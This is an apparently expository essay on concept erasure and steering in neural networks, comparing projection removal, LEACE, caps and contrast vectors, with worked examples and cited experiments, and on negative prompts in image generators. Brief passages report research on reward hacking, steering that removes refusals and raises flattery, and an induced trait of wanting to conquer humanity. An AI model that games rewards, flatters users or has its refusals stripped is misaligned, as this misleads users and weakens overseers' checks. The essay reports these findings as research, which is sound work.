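The average of −1 and 3 is 1, so the means are still (3, 1) and (1, 1), and v is still (2, 0). After projection removal, the cat texts are at (0, −1) and (0, 3), and the others are at (0, 1). Both means are now (0, 1), so the theorem applies. If half of the texts are about cats, a linear probe minimizes cross-entropy by giving every text a 50% chance of being about cats.

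But a probe that computes (y − 1)² gets 4 for every cat text and 0 for every other text, so it still detects the concept without error after projection removal.

A language model's later layers can do a similar calculation with two ordinary feed-forward units. One could output the amount by which y exceeds 1, and the other the amount by which y falls below 1. Their outputs would sum to 2 for cat texts and 0 for the rest. A real model may or may not contain such a pair for a given concept.

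A linear rule chosen by looking at the data, "y is above 2", would still classify 75% of the texts correctly (all of those without cats and half of those with them). This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only convex losses, because counting mistakes is not a convex loss. But it means that a concept described as "hidden from every linear probe" can still be partly detectable with a linear rule.

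### The LEACE edit

Many edits make the means equal. Replacing every activation with a row of zeros would do it, and would also destroy everything else. Belrose and colleagues worked out which edit does the least damage, in the sense of the smallest average squared change to the activations. They considered all *affine* edits, meaning those that multiply the activation by a matrix and add a constant. The answer is LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure:

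h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts μ, the average activation over all the data, from h. W then rescales the result so that the data vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result from h.

For a yes-or-no concept, this simplifies to

h − v [v · Σ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [v · Σ⁻¹v]

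where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each pair of numbers in the activation varies together. LEACE therefore moves an activation along the same line as projection removal does. The two edits differ only in how far they move it.

Belrose and colleagues give a small example in which projection removal changes activations more than LEACE does. Two activations with the concept are at (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and two without it are at (1, 0) and (−1, −2). So y is x plus 1 when the concept is present and x minus 1 when it is absent. The difference between the two groups' means, v, is (0, 2), so projection removal sets y to 0 everywhere. This removes the concept, but it also removes the part of y that equals x, which is unrelated to the concept. LEACE sets y equal to x. Both edits make the two groups' means equal, but the average squared change is 2 for projection removal and 1 for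 LEACE.

### Measuring from the data mean

The other difference is the starting point. Projection removal measures the concept's component from zero, while LEACE measures it from μ.

In the cat example, if half of the texts are about cats, μ is (2, 1). Projection removal moves both the cat and non-cat averages to (0, 1), which is not a typical activation for either kind of text. If x and y are uncorrelated, LEACE moves both averages to (2, 1), halfway between them. Projection removal moves the averages by 3 and 1, so the mean squared movement is 5, compared with 1 for LEACE, which moves each average by 1.

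This works because adding the same amount to every activation doesn't change the difference between the means. The edit's constant can therefore be chosen to make the change as small as possible, which means keeping the overall average where it was. Suppose instead that only 1% of the texts mention cats. Then μ is (1.02, 1), and LEACE moves the average cat text almost exactly to where cat-free texts already are, while barely moving the average cat-free text. Projection removal would still send everything to (0, 1).

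Zero is not a neutral value for the later layers of a trained model. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) examines this in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. The average activation there is far from zero, with a length between a third and 44% of a typical activation's, and it keeps most feed-forward units below their thresholds. When Tuomi set the component along this average direction to zero at one layer, the share of units firing strongly rose from 1% to nearly 10%. Removing the same amount along a random direction raised it by only 0.15 percentage points. Two other small models, from different families, responded in the same way.

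Tuomi removed the average direction, a much harsher edit than removing the concept of cats. But unless a concept direction is exactly perpendicular to the average, projection removal also takes out a little of the average, which LEACE avoids. Gaintseva and colleagues proved that the two methods are the same when the data have a mean of zero and vary equally and independently in every direction. That proof doesn't cover Phi-2, because the mean of its activations is far from zero.

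Belrose and colleagues also compared LEACE with SAL, an older method that measures from zero and ignores correlations. They removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of seven language models and measured how well the models still predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). These are the results for LLaMA 7B:

| Edit at every layer | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
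| Random directions removed | 0.69 |
| LEACE | 1.73 |
| SAL | 3.24 |
| *For comparison: guessing from token frequency alone* | 2.90 |

After SAL, the model predicted text worse than a table of token frequencies would. SAL did worse than LEACE in all seven models, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the starting point from that of the correlations. Part of speech is an extreme case, since a model can hardly write a sentence without it. Removing the concept of cats should do far less damage, and the paper recommends testing much narrower concepts.

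Unlike projection removal, LEACE can lengthen an activation. In early runs, the activations at some layers grew until the calculation failed. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending LEACE with an ordinary projection wherever LEACE alone would have lengthened the activations.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The LEACE guarantee covers one layer at a time. Later layers can write the concept back into the residual stream, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) projects its direction out at all 80 layers of a model. Even then, the unwanted behaviour became rarer but did not disappear. Belrose and colleagues fit a new edit at each layer in turn, from the bottom up, because each edit changes the activations that the next layer produces.

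Subtracting v is also only guaranteed to make the means equal for the kind of text used to estimate v. A researcher might estimate v from encyclopedia articles about cats and then subtract it while a model writes a pet guide. If cats shift the average activation differently in pet guides, the means for pet guides will still differ after the subtraction.

Two groups with equal means can still differ in other ways. In the example with two kinds of cat text, y varies among the cat texts and is constant among the others, and LEACE does not remove this difference. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) add a step to reduce such differences in spread, and note that a newly trained nonlinear probe can still detect what remains. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging other information, unless someone knows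 in detail how the data arose.

### Subtracting only where the concept is present

Constant subtraction overshoots because it subtracts v from every activation, whether or not the activation contains the concept. If the software could detect which activations contained the concept, it could subtract v from only those. In the example, the average cat-free text would stay at (1, 1) and the average cat text would move there, closing the gap.

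EleutherAI derived the smallest possible edit for this situation, where the labels are known. When half of the texts have the concept, the edit subtracts half of v from those texts and adds half of v to the others, which moves both averages to (2, 1). Unlike projection removal, this preserves the variation in x within each group. But a text that the model is still writing has no label, so a classifier would have to guess it.

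*One-sided removal* uses the activation itself as a crude classifier. It removes the component along the concept direction when that component is positive and does nothing when it is negative:

h − max(h · v̂, 0) v̂

*CASteer* (2025) offers this as an option for removing concepts from image generators. *RASteer* (2026) points out that the edit still alters any other concept whose activations have a positive component along the same direction.

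Zero is again an arbitrary dividing line. In the cat example both averages have a positive x, so one-sided removal does exactly what projection removal does. A *cap* replaces zero with a threshold τ, and subtracts only the excess above it:

h − max(h · v̂ − τ, 0) v̂

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) applies caps to the tokens of a model's written reasoning, choosing τ to disturb the wanted reasoning as little as possible. The next table compares the edits at three values of x, where −1 represents a text even further from cats than the average cat-free text.

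| Edit | x = 3 (average with cats) | x = 1 (average without) | x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant subtraction, α = 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Projection removal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LEACE, with a data mean of 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One-sided removal | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Cap at τ = 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The cap doesn't always make the averages equal, as it does in this table, because real texts scatter around their averages. Suppose x is 2 or 4 in cat texts and 0 or 2 in the others, with equal probability. A cap at 1 turns both cat values into 1 and the others into 0 and 1. The averages are now 1 and 0.5, and a linear probe can learn something from that gap. One-sided edits alter concept-free text less, but they lack the guarantee that comes with equal means.

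Lowering the cap τ strengthens the effect but also changes more of the text that should stay the same. Capping a single layer may not be enough. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used a minimum instead of a maximum to keep chatbots in their usual assistant persona, and found that it had to be applied to several layers at once to have a useful effect.

### Tokens aligned against the concept

Subtracting a direction can also make unrelated words more likely. The final matrix multiplication computes each token's logit as the dot product of the activation with that token's vector. Subtracting a concept direction therefore lowers the logits of tokens whose vectors point the same way as the concept and raises the logits of tokens whose vectors point the opposite way.

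*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect in Steerling-8B, a model whose architecture gives each concept its own direction. Subtracting the contribution of a concept labelled "academic and commercial publishing" made words about publishing less likely, as intended. But it also made "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely, two words with no obvious connection to publishing whose directions happen to oppose that of the concept.

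Suppose the cat direction has a dot product of 2 with "cat", 0 with "dog" and −1 with "breakpoints". Subtracting three times this direction lowers the logit of "cat" by 6 and raises that of "breakpoints" by 3. The odds of "breakpoints" against "dog" rise by a factor of e³, or about 20. One such token would hardly matter if it started out very unlikely, but a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and many will point slightly away from any given concept.

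Madsen and colleagues solve this by subtracting only from tokens whose dot product with the concept is positive:

new logit = old logit − s · max(a, 0)

Here a is the token's dot product with the concept direction and s is the subtraction strength. The logit for "cat" still drops by 6, while the logits for "dog" and "breakpoints" don't change. Since s is finite, the model can still output "cat", as it can under negative guidance.

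This rule checks each token, whereas one-sided removal checks the activation. If an activation has a positive cat component, that component lowers the score of "breakpoints", and removing it lets the score rise to the level that the rest of the activation supports. One-sided removal therefore raises opposing tokens too, but not above that level. Constant subtraction can raise them above it, especially in text that had no cats in it.

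The published example covers a single concept in an unusual model. Ordinary language models rescale the activation before the final multiplication, but subtraction at the last layer should still have a similar side effect. When the subtraction happens in the middle of the model, the later layers make it much harder to predict which tokens it will boost.

### Why the best vector is still incomplete

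Researchers have good reason to use the difference of means as the concept direction. Im and Li proved that it is the best constant shift for a set of contrast pairs, each made up of one activation with the concept and one without. Subtracting it from every activation with the concept brings them closer to their partners, in average squared distance, than subtracting any other single vector would. This is because the difference of means is the mean of the differences within pairs, and the mean of a set of points minimizes the average squared distance to them.

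A second argument applies when we don't know how the model represents the concept. Suppose a later part of the model detects cats by taking a weighted sum of the activation, with weights β. EleutherAI's blog post proves that if this detector would predict the researcher's labels better than a constant guess, then β has a positive dot product with v, so subtracting v always lowers the detector's score. No other direction has this guarantee. For example, with β = (1, −5), subtracting v = (2, 0) lowers the score by 2, but subtracting (2, 2) would raise it by 8.

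That guarantee covers the direction of the change but not its size. If the dot product of β and v is positive but tiny, subtracting v will hardly affect the detector. The argument also assumes a linear detector, but a model's later layers don't have to be linear.

Im and Li's result has a similar limit, because the vector that minimizes the average distance can still leave a large distance. The two kinds of cat text in the earlier example are at (3, 3) and (3, −1). If each is paired with a cat-free text at (1, 1), the differences are (2, 2) and (2, −2), and their average is (2, 0). Subtracting this average moves the cat texts to (1, 3) and (1, −1). The average squared distance to their partners falls from 8 to 4, and no other single vector lowers it further. But each cat text is still 2 away from its partner in the second coordinate, which the quadratic probe used.

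In Im and Li's tests, subtracting the mean difference suppressed all seven behaviours better than the other vectors did, but the answers showing those behaviours still had average probabilities of 14% to 32%.

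## Features that the target shares with other concepts

Both methods subtract the difference between two prompts or two sets of texts. Features that the two share cancel out, and every difference between them goes into the subtraction, whether or not it belongs to the target. A poorly chosen pair can therefore leave part of the target in place or remove something the user wanted to keep.

### Cats, dogs and animals

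Suppose a model represents cats and dogs with two features each, and one of the two is the same:

cat = animal + feline

dog = animal + canine

Real concepts have many more features, but these are enough to show the problem. Assume that the three features have equal length and are at right angles to each other, and that neutral text contains none of them.

A researcher who pairs texts about cats with texts about dogs gets the direction

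cat − dog = feline − canine

Suppose cat texts have the features "animal" and "feline", and dog texts have "animal" and "canine". Subtracting the dog activations from the cat activations gives the direction feline − canine, because "animal" cancels. Subtracting this direction from a cat text's activations removes "feline" and adds "canine" but leaves "animal" unchanged. The result is animal + canine, which are the features of a dog text.

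Pairing texts about cats with neutral texts gives animal + feline instead. Subtracting that from a cat text leaves neutral text, as intended. But subtracting it from a dog text also removes "animal", leaving canine − feline, a text with some things associated with dogs but no animal. The table also shows the effect of projection removal using the same two directions.

| Edit | A cat text becomes | A dog text becomes |
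|---|---|---|
| Subtract cat − dog | animal + canine | animal + 2 canine − feline |
| Subtract cat − neutral | neutral | canine − feline |
| Project out cat − dog | animal + ½ feline + ½ canine | animal + ½ feline + ½ canine |
| Project out cat − neutral | neutral | ½ animal + canine − ½ feline |

Projecting out the cat − dog direction makes cat and dog texts identical, so no probe can tell them apart. But the cat text keeps half of its "feline" component, and the dog text gains some. A probe that compares cat texts with neutral texts would still detect the cat texts. The LEACE guarantee covers only the two groups whose means the edit made equal, which here are cat and dog texts.

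Comparing cats with the average of many other animals reduces the first error. With ten other animals, the direction is "feline" minus a tenth of each animal's own feature. The shared "animal" feature still cancels, and subtracting the direction from a cat text adds only a small amount of each other animal's feature.

Whether to keep "animal" when removing "cat" depends on the purpose of the text, which the geometry of the activations can't determine. A pet guide should keep it. Someone who wants no animals in a text would choose the comparison between cat text and neutral text, because subtracting that difference also affects dogs. Litter trays are a harder case, because rabbits use them too.

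### The same choice in a negative prompt

Negative guidance can make both errors as well. It works with the logarithms of probabilities, so suppose, as a rough approximation, that each feature of a prompt adds its own amount to a word's score. If the ordinary prompt asks for a guide to choosing a dog and the negative prompt asks for one about choosing a cat, the guidance rule at γ = 3 gives

(animal + feline) + 3 (canine − feline) = animal + 3 canine − 2 feline

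"Animal" keeps its normal weight at any γ. "Vet", which is about equally likely after both prompts, gets a multiplier of 1, while "leash" gets a multiplier of 100 if it is ten times as likely after the dog prompt. The resulting guide contains more of what distinguishes dogs from cats than the ordinary prompt would have produced.

Now suppose that the user wants a guide to choosing a present for a child, again without cats, and uses the same negative prompt. The result is

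(animal + feline) + 3 (present − animal − feline) = 3 present − 2 animal − 2 feline

A negative prompt for cats also steers the output away from other things related to animals, such as toy horses and books about whales. Rewording the negative prompt won't help much, because any description of cats also implies "animal". "Animal" would cancel only if the ordinary prompt implied animals too, which would change the request.

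Activation subtraction gives researchers more choice over what to compare the target with. They can compare cats with dogs, or with ten other animals, and then subtract the resulting direction while the model writes a guide to presents. Negative guidance always uses the user's own request as one side of the comparison, unless the software runs a third prompt.

### Why contrast pairs are balanced

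Shared features cancel only if both sides of the comparison contain them equally. In contrastive activation addition, for example, researchers read the activation at the letter of the multiple-choice answer, "A" or "B". If the flattering answer were always "A", the average difference would contain flattery plus the difference between the letters. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) explain in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that researchers therefore randomise which letter goes with the trait.

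Some algebra shows how well this works. When "A" marks the trait, the difference within the pair is trait + (A − B). When "B" marks it, the difference is trait − (A − B). If a share q of the pairs put the trait at "A", the average is

trait + (2q − 1)(A − B)

The letters cancel exactly when q is 50%, but 80% of the letter difference remains when q is 90%. Random assignment brings q close to 50% but not exactly there, so it typically leaves about 5% of the letter difference with the 340 pairs that Mayne and colleagues used, and about 14% with 50 pairs. Assigning exactly half of the pairs to each letter would remove this remainder.

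Letters are easy to balance because everyone knows about them, but differences in topic, style, formatting and length are harder to notice. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a difference in topic to test how much damage an unnoticed difference can do. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, and sorted the instructions in the data into five groups by topic. They then built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group.

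The vectors from the skewed data mostly represented the planted topic. Their cosine similarity with the topic's direction, which is 0 for vectors at right angles and 1 for vectors pointing the same way, reached 0.849. The square of the cosine is the share of a vector's squared length that lies along the other vector, so about 72% of the squared length lay along the topic's direction. Xenos and colleagues added these vectors to the model's activations to make it write about the concepts. The score, which combines how strongly the concept appears with fluency and relevance to the instruction, fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2.

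Removing the topic's direction from the vector before using it raised the score to 0.583, slightly above the score with balanced data. The planted topic therefore explains essentially all of the loss in this test.

This repair requires knowing which topic to remove, but the paper's own method, contrastive covariance steering, does not. It takes the difference between the target's mean and the average of the means for all the concepts in the dataset, then keeps only the parts along directions in which the target's activations vary more than those of the other concepts. The resulting vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.071 with the planted topic, and the method scored 0.543.

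In the cat example, this method will tend to leave "animal" out of the cat vector if the other concepts include dogs and horses, because activations for those also vary along "animal". It won't if the other concepts are only fishing and dates. In a separate test, Xenos and colleagues found that five to ten comparison concepts gave most of the benefit. The score peaked at 20 and was lower at 50, and they suggest that a large set can bring in noise or concepts correlated with the target.

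### Subtracting the context of a single word

A model's activation on a text about cats reflects the particular sentence it is in the middle of, as well as the subject. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, developed *tail subtraction* to cancel this context. For the concept "dog", they wrote a prompt with an instruction to answer with a sentence about dogs, three examples, and a new question whose answer breaks off at "I feel less stressed with my". They recorded the activation at this last word, where the model is about to write "dog". Then they ran the final question and its unfinished answer without the instruction and examples, and subtracted that activation from the first.

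The two activations were similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.82 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.55 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma and Qwen, well over half of the squared length therefore came from the sentence and the chat format, which had nothing to do with dogs.

Ye and colleagues compared three ways of building a vector for 20 targets, including cats, coffee, anger, flattery and refusal. They added each vector to the activations while the model answered unrelated questions. The table gives the share of answers that showed the target and were still readable, averaged over the four families of targets, at the best layer and strength they found.

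| Vector | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the examples with the target | 29% | 17% | 41% |
| The same, minus ordinary negative examples | 60% | 35% | 58% |
| The same, minus matched tails | 86% | 55% | 73% |

Subtracting negative examples helped a great deal, and subtracting matched tails helped more. This may be because a negative example has content of its own (the "canine" in cat − dog), while a tail has very little, but the experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

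These results are about adding a concept, and a vector that works well for adding cats may not work well for removing them. Tail subtraction is a careful way of comparing text about cats with neutral text, so the vector for cats should still contain "animal". That does no harm when adding cats, since cats are animals, but using the same vector to keep cats out of a pet guide would also take "animal" out of the passages on dogs. The test with the planted topic shows that an unbalanced dataset spoils the vector, but it doesn't measure how much of a target such a vector would leave behind in a removal task.

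### Trying to read what a vector contains

It would help to check a vector for shared features, such as "animal" or "canine", before subtracting it. In 2024, researchers hoped to do this with *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many features in the dictionary correspond to concepts people recognize. Earlier attempts to use sparse autoencoders on contrast vectors had given mixed results, and Mayne and colleagues identified two reasons.

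Researchers used Gemma 2 2B to build a vector for a model's willingness to accept correction, and passed it through an autoencoder. They did the same with a vector of zeros, which contains no features, and the results were almost identical. The strongest feature had a value of 95 for the real vector and 89 for the zeros, and the second strongest had a value of 36 for both.

This happens because subtracting activations to make a contrast vector cancels the components that all activations share, whatever the text. The autoencoder has a built-in offset that compensates for these components. When they are missing, the offset shows up as features that the vector doesn't contain. Making the vector longer doesn't restore the missing components.

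The other reason is that the autoencoder can only add features, not subtract them. The vector cat − dog contains a negative amount of "canine", which the autoencoder would set to zero. Someone who inspected the vector this way would not learn that subtracting it inserts dogs. This affects a large part of a typical vector, since 51% of the features that fired on either side of the pairs fired more strongly on the negative side. A different, positive feature can also appear in place of the missing negative one. Mayne and colleagues found a feature that fired on the negative prompts but got a value of zero, while a nearly opposite feature appeared that rarely fired on any of the prompts.

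They suggested running the autoencoder on each side of a pair separately and subtracting afterwards, which avoids both problems. Xenos and colleagues used a simpler check that needs no autoencoder, multiplying each vector by the model's final matrix to see which tokens it makes more likely. For the concept of dates in computer programs, the difference of means in Qwen3-8B made "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests" more likely, while their own vector did the same for pieces of code for handling dates. The check gives only a rough idea of what a vector from the middle of the model will do, but it would have shown that the difference of means was far off target here.

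### Superposition

Even a perfectly chosen comparison may still have side effects, because features may overlap. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, so in a model with more features than that, some must overlap, as they did in Elhage and colleagues' small networks. This is called *superposition*.

The overlap between two features' directions determines how much removing one changes the other. If both directions have length 1 and the cosine between them is c, projecting out the first removes a component of length c from the second. The second then loses c² of its squared length, which is 9% when c is 0.3.

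| Cosine between the two directions | Squared length that projection removal takes from the other |
|---|---|
| 0.016 | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.85 | 72% |

Constant subtraction can weaken the second feature more than projection removal does at the same cosine. Suppose a text contains the second feature at a strength of 1 and doesn't contain the target. Subtracting the target's direction once lowers the reading along the second feature from 1 to 0.7, while projection removal lowers it to 0.91.

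The first row is the typical cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions. If a model's features pointed in random directions, removing one would hardly affect any other, though small changes to thousands of features might still add up. Large cosines are more likely to come from related concepts. In the example, the cosine between "cat" and "dog" is 0.5, entirely because they share an "animal" component.

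Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, measured the overlap between celebrities' activations in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each of 100 celebrities, they averaged the activations for the name in the part of the generator that processes the prompt. The cosine similarity was 0.39 between Barack Obama and Joe Biden, 0.46 between Cristiano Ronaldo and Lionel Messi, and 0.51 between Scarlett Johansson and Natalie Portman. Projecting out Johansson's raw activation would therefore remove about a quarter of the squared length of Portman's.

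### Damage to other concepts

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) measured how removing one category affects others. They had Llama-3.2-3B sort news articles into four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. They kept only the articles it sorted correctly, so its accuracy was 100% before any edit. They calculated the direction for each category as its mean activation minus the mean for the other three, and applied the edits at one layer in the middle of the model.

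The table gives the range over the four categories. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and was 7 before the edits.

| Edit | Accuracy lost on the target category | Accuracy lost on the others | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant subtraction, direction from the average over all tokens | 3–100 points | 1–35 points | 0.9–1.4 |
| Constant subtraction, direction from the last token | 94–100 points | 3–44 points | 2–6 |
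| Projection removal | 100 points | 92–100 points | 902–1,068 |

Projection removal removed the other categories along with the target, but shared features are probably not the main reason. A perplexity of around 1,000 means that the model could no longer predict text of any kind, and the comparison with the other three categories should have cancelled whatever all news articles have in common. A more likely cause is that the direction overlapped with the large average activation that keeps later units below their thresholds, as in Tuomi's experiment with Phi-2, though Haider and colleagues didn't test this.

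Constant subtraction using the last token nearly eliminated each target category, but it also reduced performance on the others by 3 to 44 points. For one target, the average probability that the model gave to the right answer on the other three categories rose from 44% to 71%. This would be expected if the subtraction inserted features of the other categories, as with "canine", since subtracting target − others adds the others. For the remaining three targets, this probability barely changed or fell, so the effect isn't general.

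*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of side effects. Its experiments applied five steering methods to three small models to remove refusals, reduce false statements or reduce social bias, then tested the models on 18 datasets, most of them unrelated to the behaviour being changed. Removing refusals made the models more flattering and more inclined to prolong conversations, and lowered scores on everyday moral judgments by up to 26%. Reducing false statements shifted the models' agreement with political opinions, by up to 28% to the left in one case and 25% to the right in another. Scores on reasoning tests changed by less than 2% on average.

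One of the five methods, projection removal at every layer, didn't cause the collapse that Haider and colleagues saw. Siu and colleagues had discarded any direction that noticeably changed the model's predictions on harmless instructions. A direction that raises perplexity to 1,000 would almost certainly have failed this check. Projection removal isn't destructive in itself, but some directions are unsafe to remove, and a test that takes little compute can find them.

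Siu and colleagues offer superposition as a possible explanation for the side effects but stress that their data can't confirm it. Some of the data suggest that the choice of vector matters too. In Llama-3.1-8B, two methods both targeted false statements about the world, but one made the related problem of contradicting a text in the prompt rarer and the other made it more common. If the side effects came only from how the model stores the target, the two methods should have had more similar ones. Some side effects may not come from overlapping directions. For example, a model that can no longer refuse may do worse on tests where the best answer is to decline or disagree.

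Steering only on prompts that resemble the target reduced the side effects compared with steering on every prompt, but didn't eliminate them. This filtering worked poorly for bias because bias-related prompts looked too much like ordinary ones.

### Sparing related concepts

If a model's features were available separately, a researcher could remove "feline" and leave "animal" alone. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) try this with a sparse autoencoder in *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*. They run it on both sides of each contrast pair, much as Mayne and colleagues had suggested, and look for features that fire on only one side. During generation, they set the unwanted side's features to zero and strengthen the wanted side's. If the two sides are cats and dogs, "animal" fires on both, so the method would leave it unchanged. It would still add "canine" unless the researcher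 left out the strengthening.

In tests by He and colleagues on Gemma-2-2B, this method raised the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 94% to 100%, compared with 99% for an ordinary contrast vector. Grammatical errors rose from 0.78 to 0.95 per hundred tokens with this method and to 1.18 with the contrast vector. The researchers didn't test whether related concepts survived.

Using 14 categories of encyclopedia articles, Haider and colleagues switched off the autoencoder features that fired most strongly on a target category, without checking whether the same features fired on other categories. On average they switched off only 81 of about 16,000 features, yet accuracy on the other categories fell by 17 points. One would expect this if, for example, the strongest features for cats include one for animals in general. When they switched a feature off only while its value was in the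 range typical of the target, the loss fell to 14 points. With a larger dictionary of about 65,000 features, the same restriction reduced the loss from 18 points to 10.

Shivam and colleagues designed *counterfactual feature steering* to protect related concepts. To remove Barack Obama from Stable Diffusion, they compare prompts that name him with prompts that name other celebrities, so features such as "famous person" largely cancel. They compare the prompts using the features of a sparse autoencoder and keep the 48 that best separate the two groups. During generation, the method measures how much further each token lies in Obama's direction than the average for the other prompts, and subtracts only that excess. This is the cap from the previous section, with the average of the other prompts as its threshold.

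The directions from this comparison mostly had low cosine similarities with each other, although the raw activations for the names had overlapped. The directions for Ronaldo and Messi remained more entangled.

Shivam and colleagues removed eight celebrities from an image generator, one at a time, and generated pictures of each one and of four similar people. A face-recognition network compared the new faces with those the unedited generator drew from the same prompts. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity was 0.16 for the removed person and 0.76 for the similar people. In a separate test, applying the same edit to the raw activations instead of the autoencoder's features removed the target about as well, but the similarity for related people was 0.72, compared with 0.85 with the autoencoder.

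The method also responded to descriptions of Elon Musk. "CEO of Tesla" produced 63% of the signal that his name did. Bill Gates's name produced little, so the direction wasn't just detecting rich men who run technology companies.

The face results warrant some caution because the network found no face in 21% of the pictures of removed people, and even the unedited generator didn't draw every celebrity consistently. Removing one person from a set of 100 is also an unusually favourable case, because the other 99 can serve as a comparison that shares almost everything except identity. Few concepts in text have such a close comparison set, although a list of other pets would be a reasonable start for cats.

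### Side effects without shared directions

So far, the remedy has been to find the overlap and remove it from the vector. This worked for the planted topic but failed in an experiment by Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) in *Behavioral Couplings*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 documents about an invented character with two unrelated traits, such as a love of owls and a love of acacia trees. They did the same for two other characters. After training, the model showed neither trait when asked about its own preferences.

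Hahm and colleagues then built a vector for the first trait and added it to the activations. This also produced the second trait, so a model steered towards owls named the acacia as its favourite tree. The same procedure had no such effect on a model that hadn't seen the documents.

The obvious explanation for the second trait was that the owl vector contained some of the acacia direction. A test of this measured the acacia direction at each layer, projected it out of the owl vector, and steered with the remainder. The table shows how often the second trait appeared at the best layer and strength in each case.

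| Trait added → trait measured | Original vector | Overlap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Loves owls → loves acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
| Interested in quantum mechanics → wants to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Explains science like a rubber duck → discourages friendships | 70% | 60% |

Removing the overlap made little difference. Each trait had only ten test questions, so a change of 10 points may be a single answer. The best layers and strengths shifted, which suggests the overlap had some influence, but it wasn't needed for the second trait to appear.

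One explanation is that the later layers link the two traits. The documents may have taught the model that whoever loves owls also loves acacias, so once the vector makes the activation look like that of an owl lover, the later layers add the love of acacias. Hahm and colleagues also found that telling the trained model in its prompt to love owls, without the vector, produced the love of acacias in 56% of answers, which fits this explanation. The two traits may also overlap in ways that a single direction doesn't capture. Hahm and colleagues do not identify the mechanism.

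The researchers added vectors rather than subtracting them, and created the links through unusual training. But models learn many similar links from ordinary text, such as those between cats and mice, yarn or windowsills. Subtracting a cat vector that doesn't overlap with the direction for mice could still make mice rarer in a story, if later layers introduce mice partly because of the cats. Conversely, with "feline" removed, a litter tray and a scratching post elsewhere in the text might be enough for later layers to represent the animal as a cat.

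## Experiments with negative prompts in image generators

Most measurements of how well negative prompts work come from image generators. It is easier to check a picture for an egg than to decide whether a text alludes to one. In these experiments, negative prompts usually make the unwanted object rarer but don't eliminate it.

### Where the negative prompt enters

At each step, a diffusion model predicts which part of the current image is noise, and the software takes some of that away. Rough shapes appear first and details later. With a negative prompt, the model makes two predictions from the same half-finished image, one for each prompt, and the software combines them with a rule of the same form as the one for text:

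combined prediction = negative + γ (positive − negative)

The software uses the result to remove a little noise from the image, then repeats the whole procedure, typically 20 to 50 times. Each subtraction after the first therefore acts on an image that earlier subtractions have changed, and a later step can undo what an earlier one did. A language model cannot revise its output this way, because each token is final once the software samples it.

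### When the subtraction takes effect

Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, mapped where each prompt word acted on the image as Stable Diffusion 2 generated pictures in 30 steps. They used the model's cross-attention layers, which link each patch of the image to the words of a prompt. When "glasses" was in the positive prompt for a picture of a woman, its map concentrated on her head within the first four steps. When "glasses" was the negative prompt, its map did not reach her face until step 8.

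The delay arises because the model makes the negative prediction without the positive prompt as input. Until a face takes shape in the shared image, the input to that prediction doesn't indicate where the glasses would go.

To measure this more generally, Ban and colleagues divided the strength of the negative word's map by that of the most closely related word in the positive prompt, such as "woman", and averaged the ratio over ten random seeds. For nouns, the ratio peaked near step 5, then fell as the object disappeared and nothing in the image matched the word any more. For adjectives such as "ugly", it levelled off near step 10, because an object has to form before an adjective can describe it.

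They hypothesize that deletion works by cancellation. Both predictions would include a potted plant in the same place, so subtracting one from the other removes it. In a successful example, the negative word's attention map lined up with the right place between steps 4 and 7. In a failed one, it lined up only at step 8, when the object was nearly complete, and the subtraction changed little more than fine details. These are individual pictures, so they don't show what share of failures late attention causes.

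Ban and colleagues also varied when the negative prompt started. In one example, removing the object took about ten steps when the negative prompt began at step 1, but about four when it began at step 6. Starting it after step 11 no longer worked. They therefore proposed using the negative prompt only during steps 5 to 15. They tested this on 1,000 captions from each of six datasets, with five images per caption. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, listed the objects in each original picture, and the researchers tried to remove them from a new version.

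| Object removed, according to | Negative prompt at every step | Steps 5–15 only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 63% | 54% |
| Human judges | 80% | 65% |

(The paper's caption labels the two columns the other way round, but only this reading fits the paper's discussion and the ratio it reports between the two rates.) Even at full length, the negative prompt failed to remove the object from a fifth of the pictures that people judged and over a third of those GPT-4V judged. The shorter window removed fewer objects but did less damage, and human judges found its pictures closer to the originals in 88% of comparisons.

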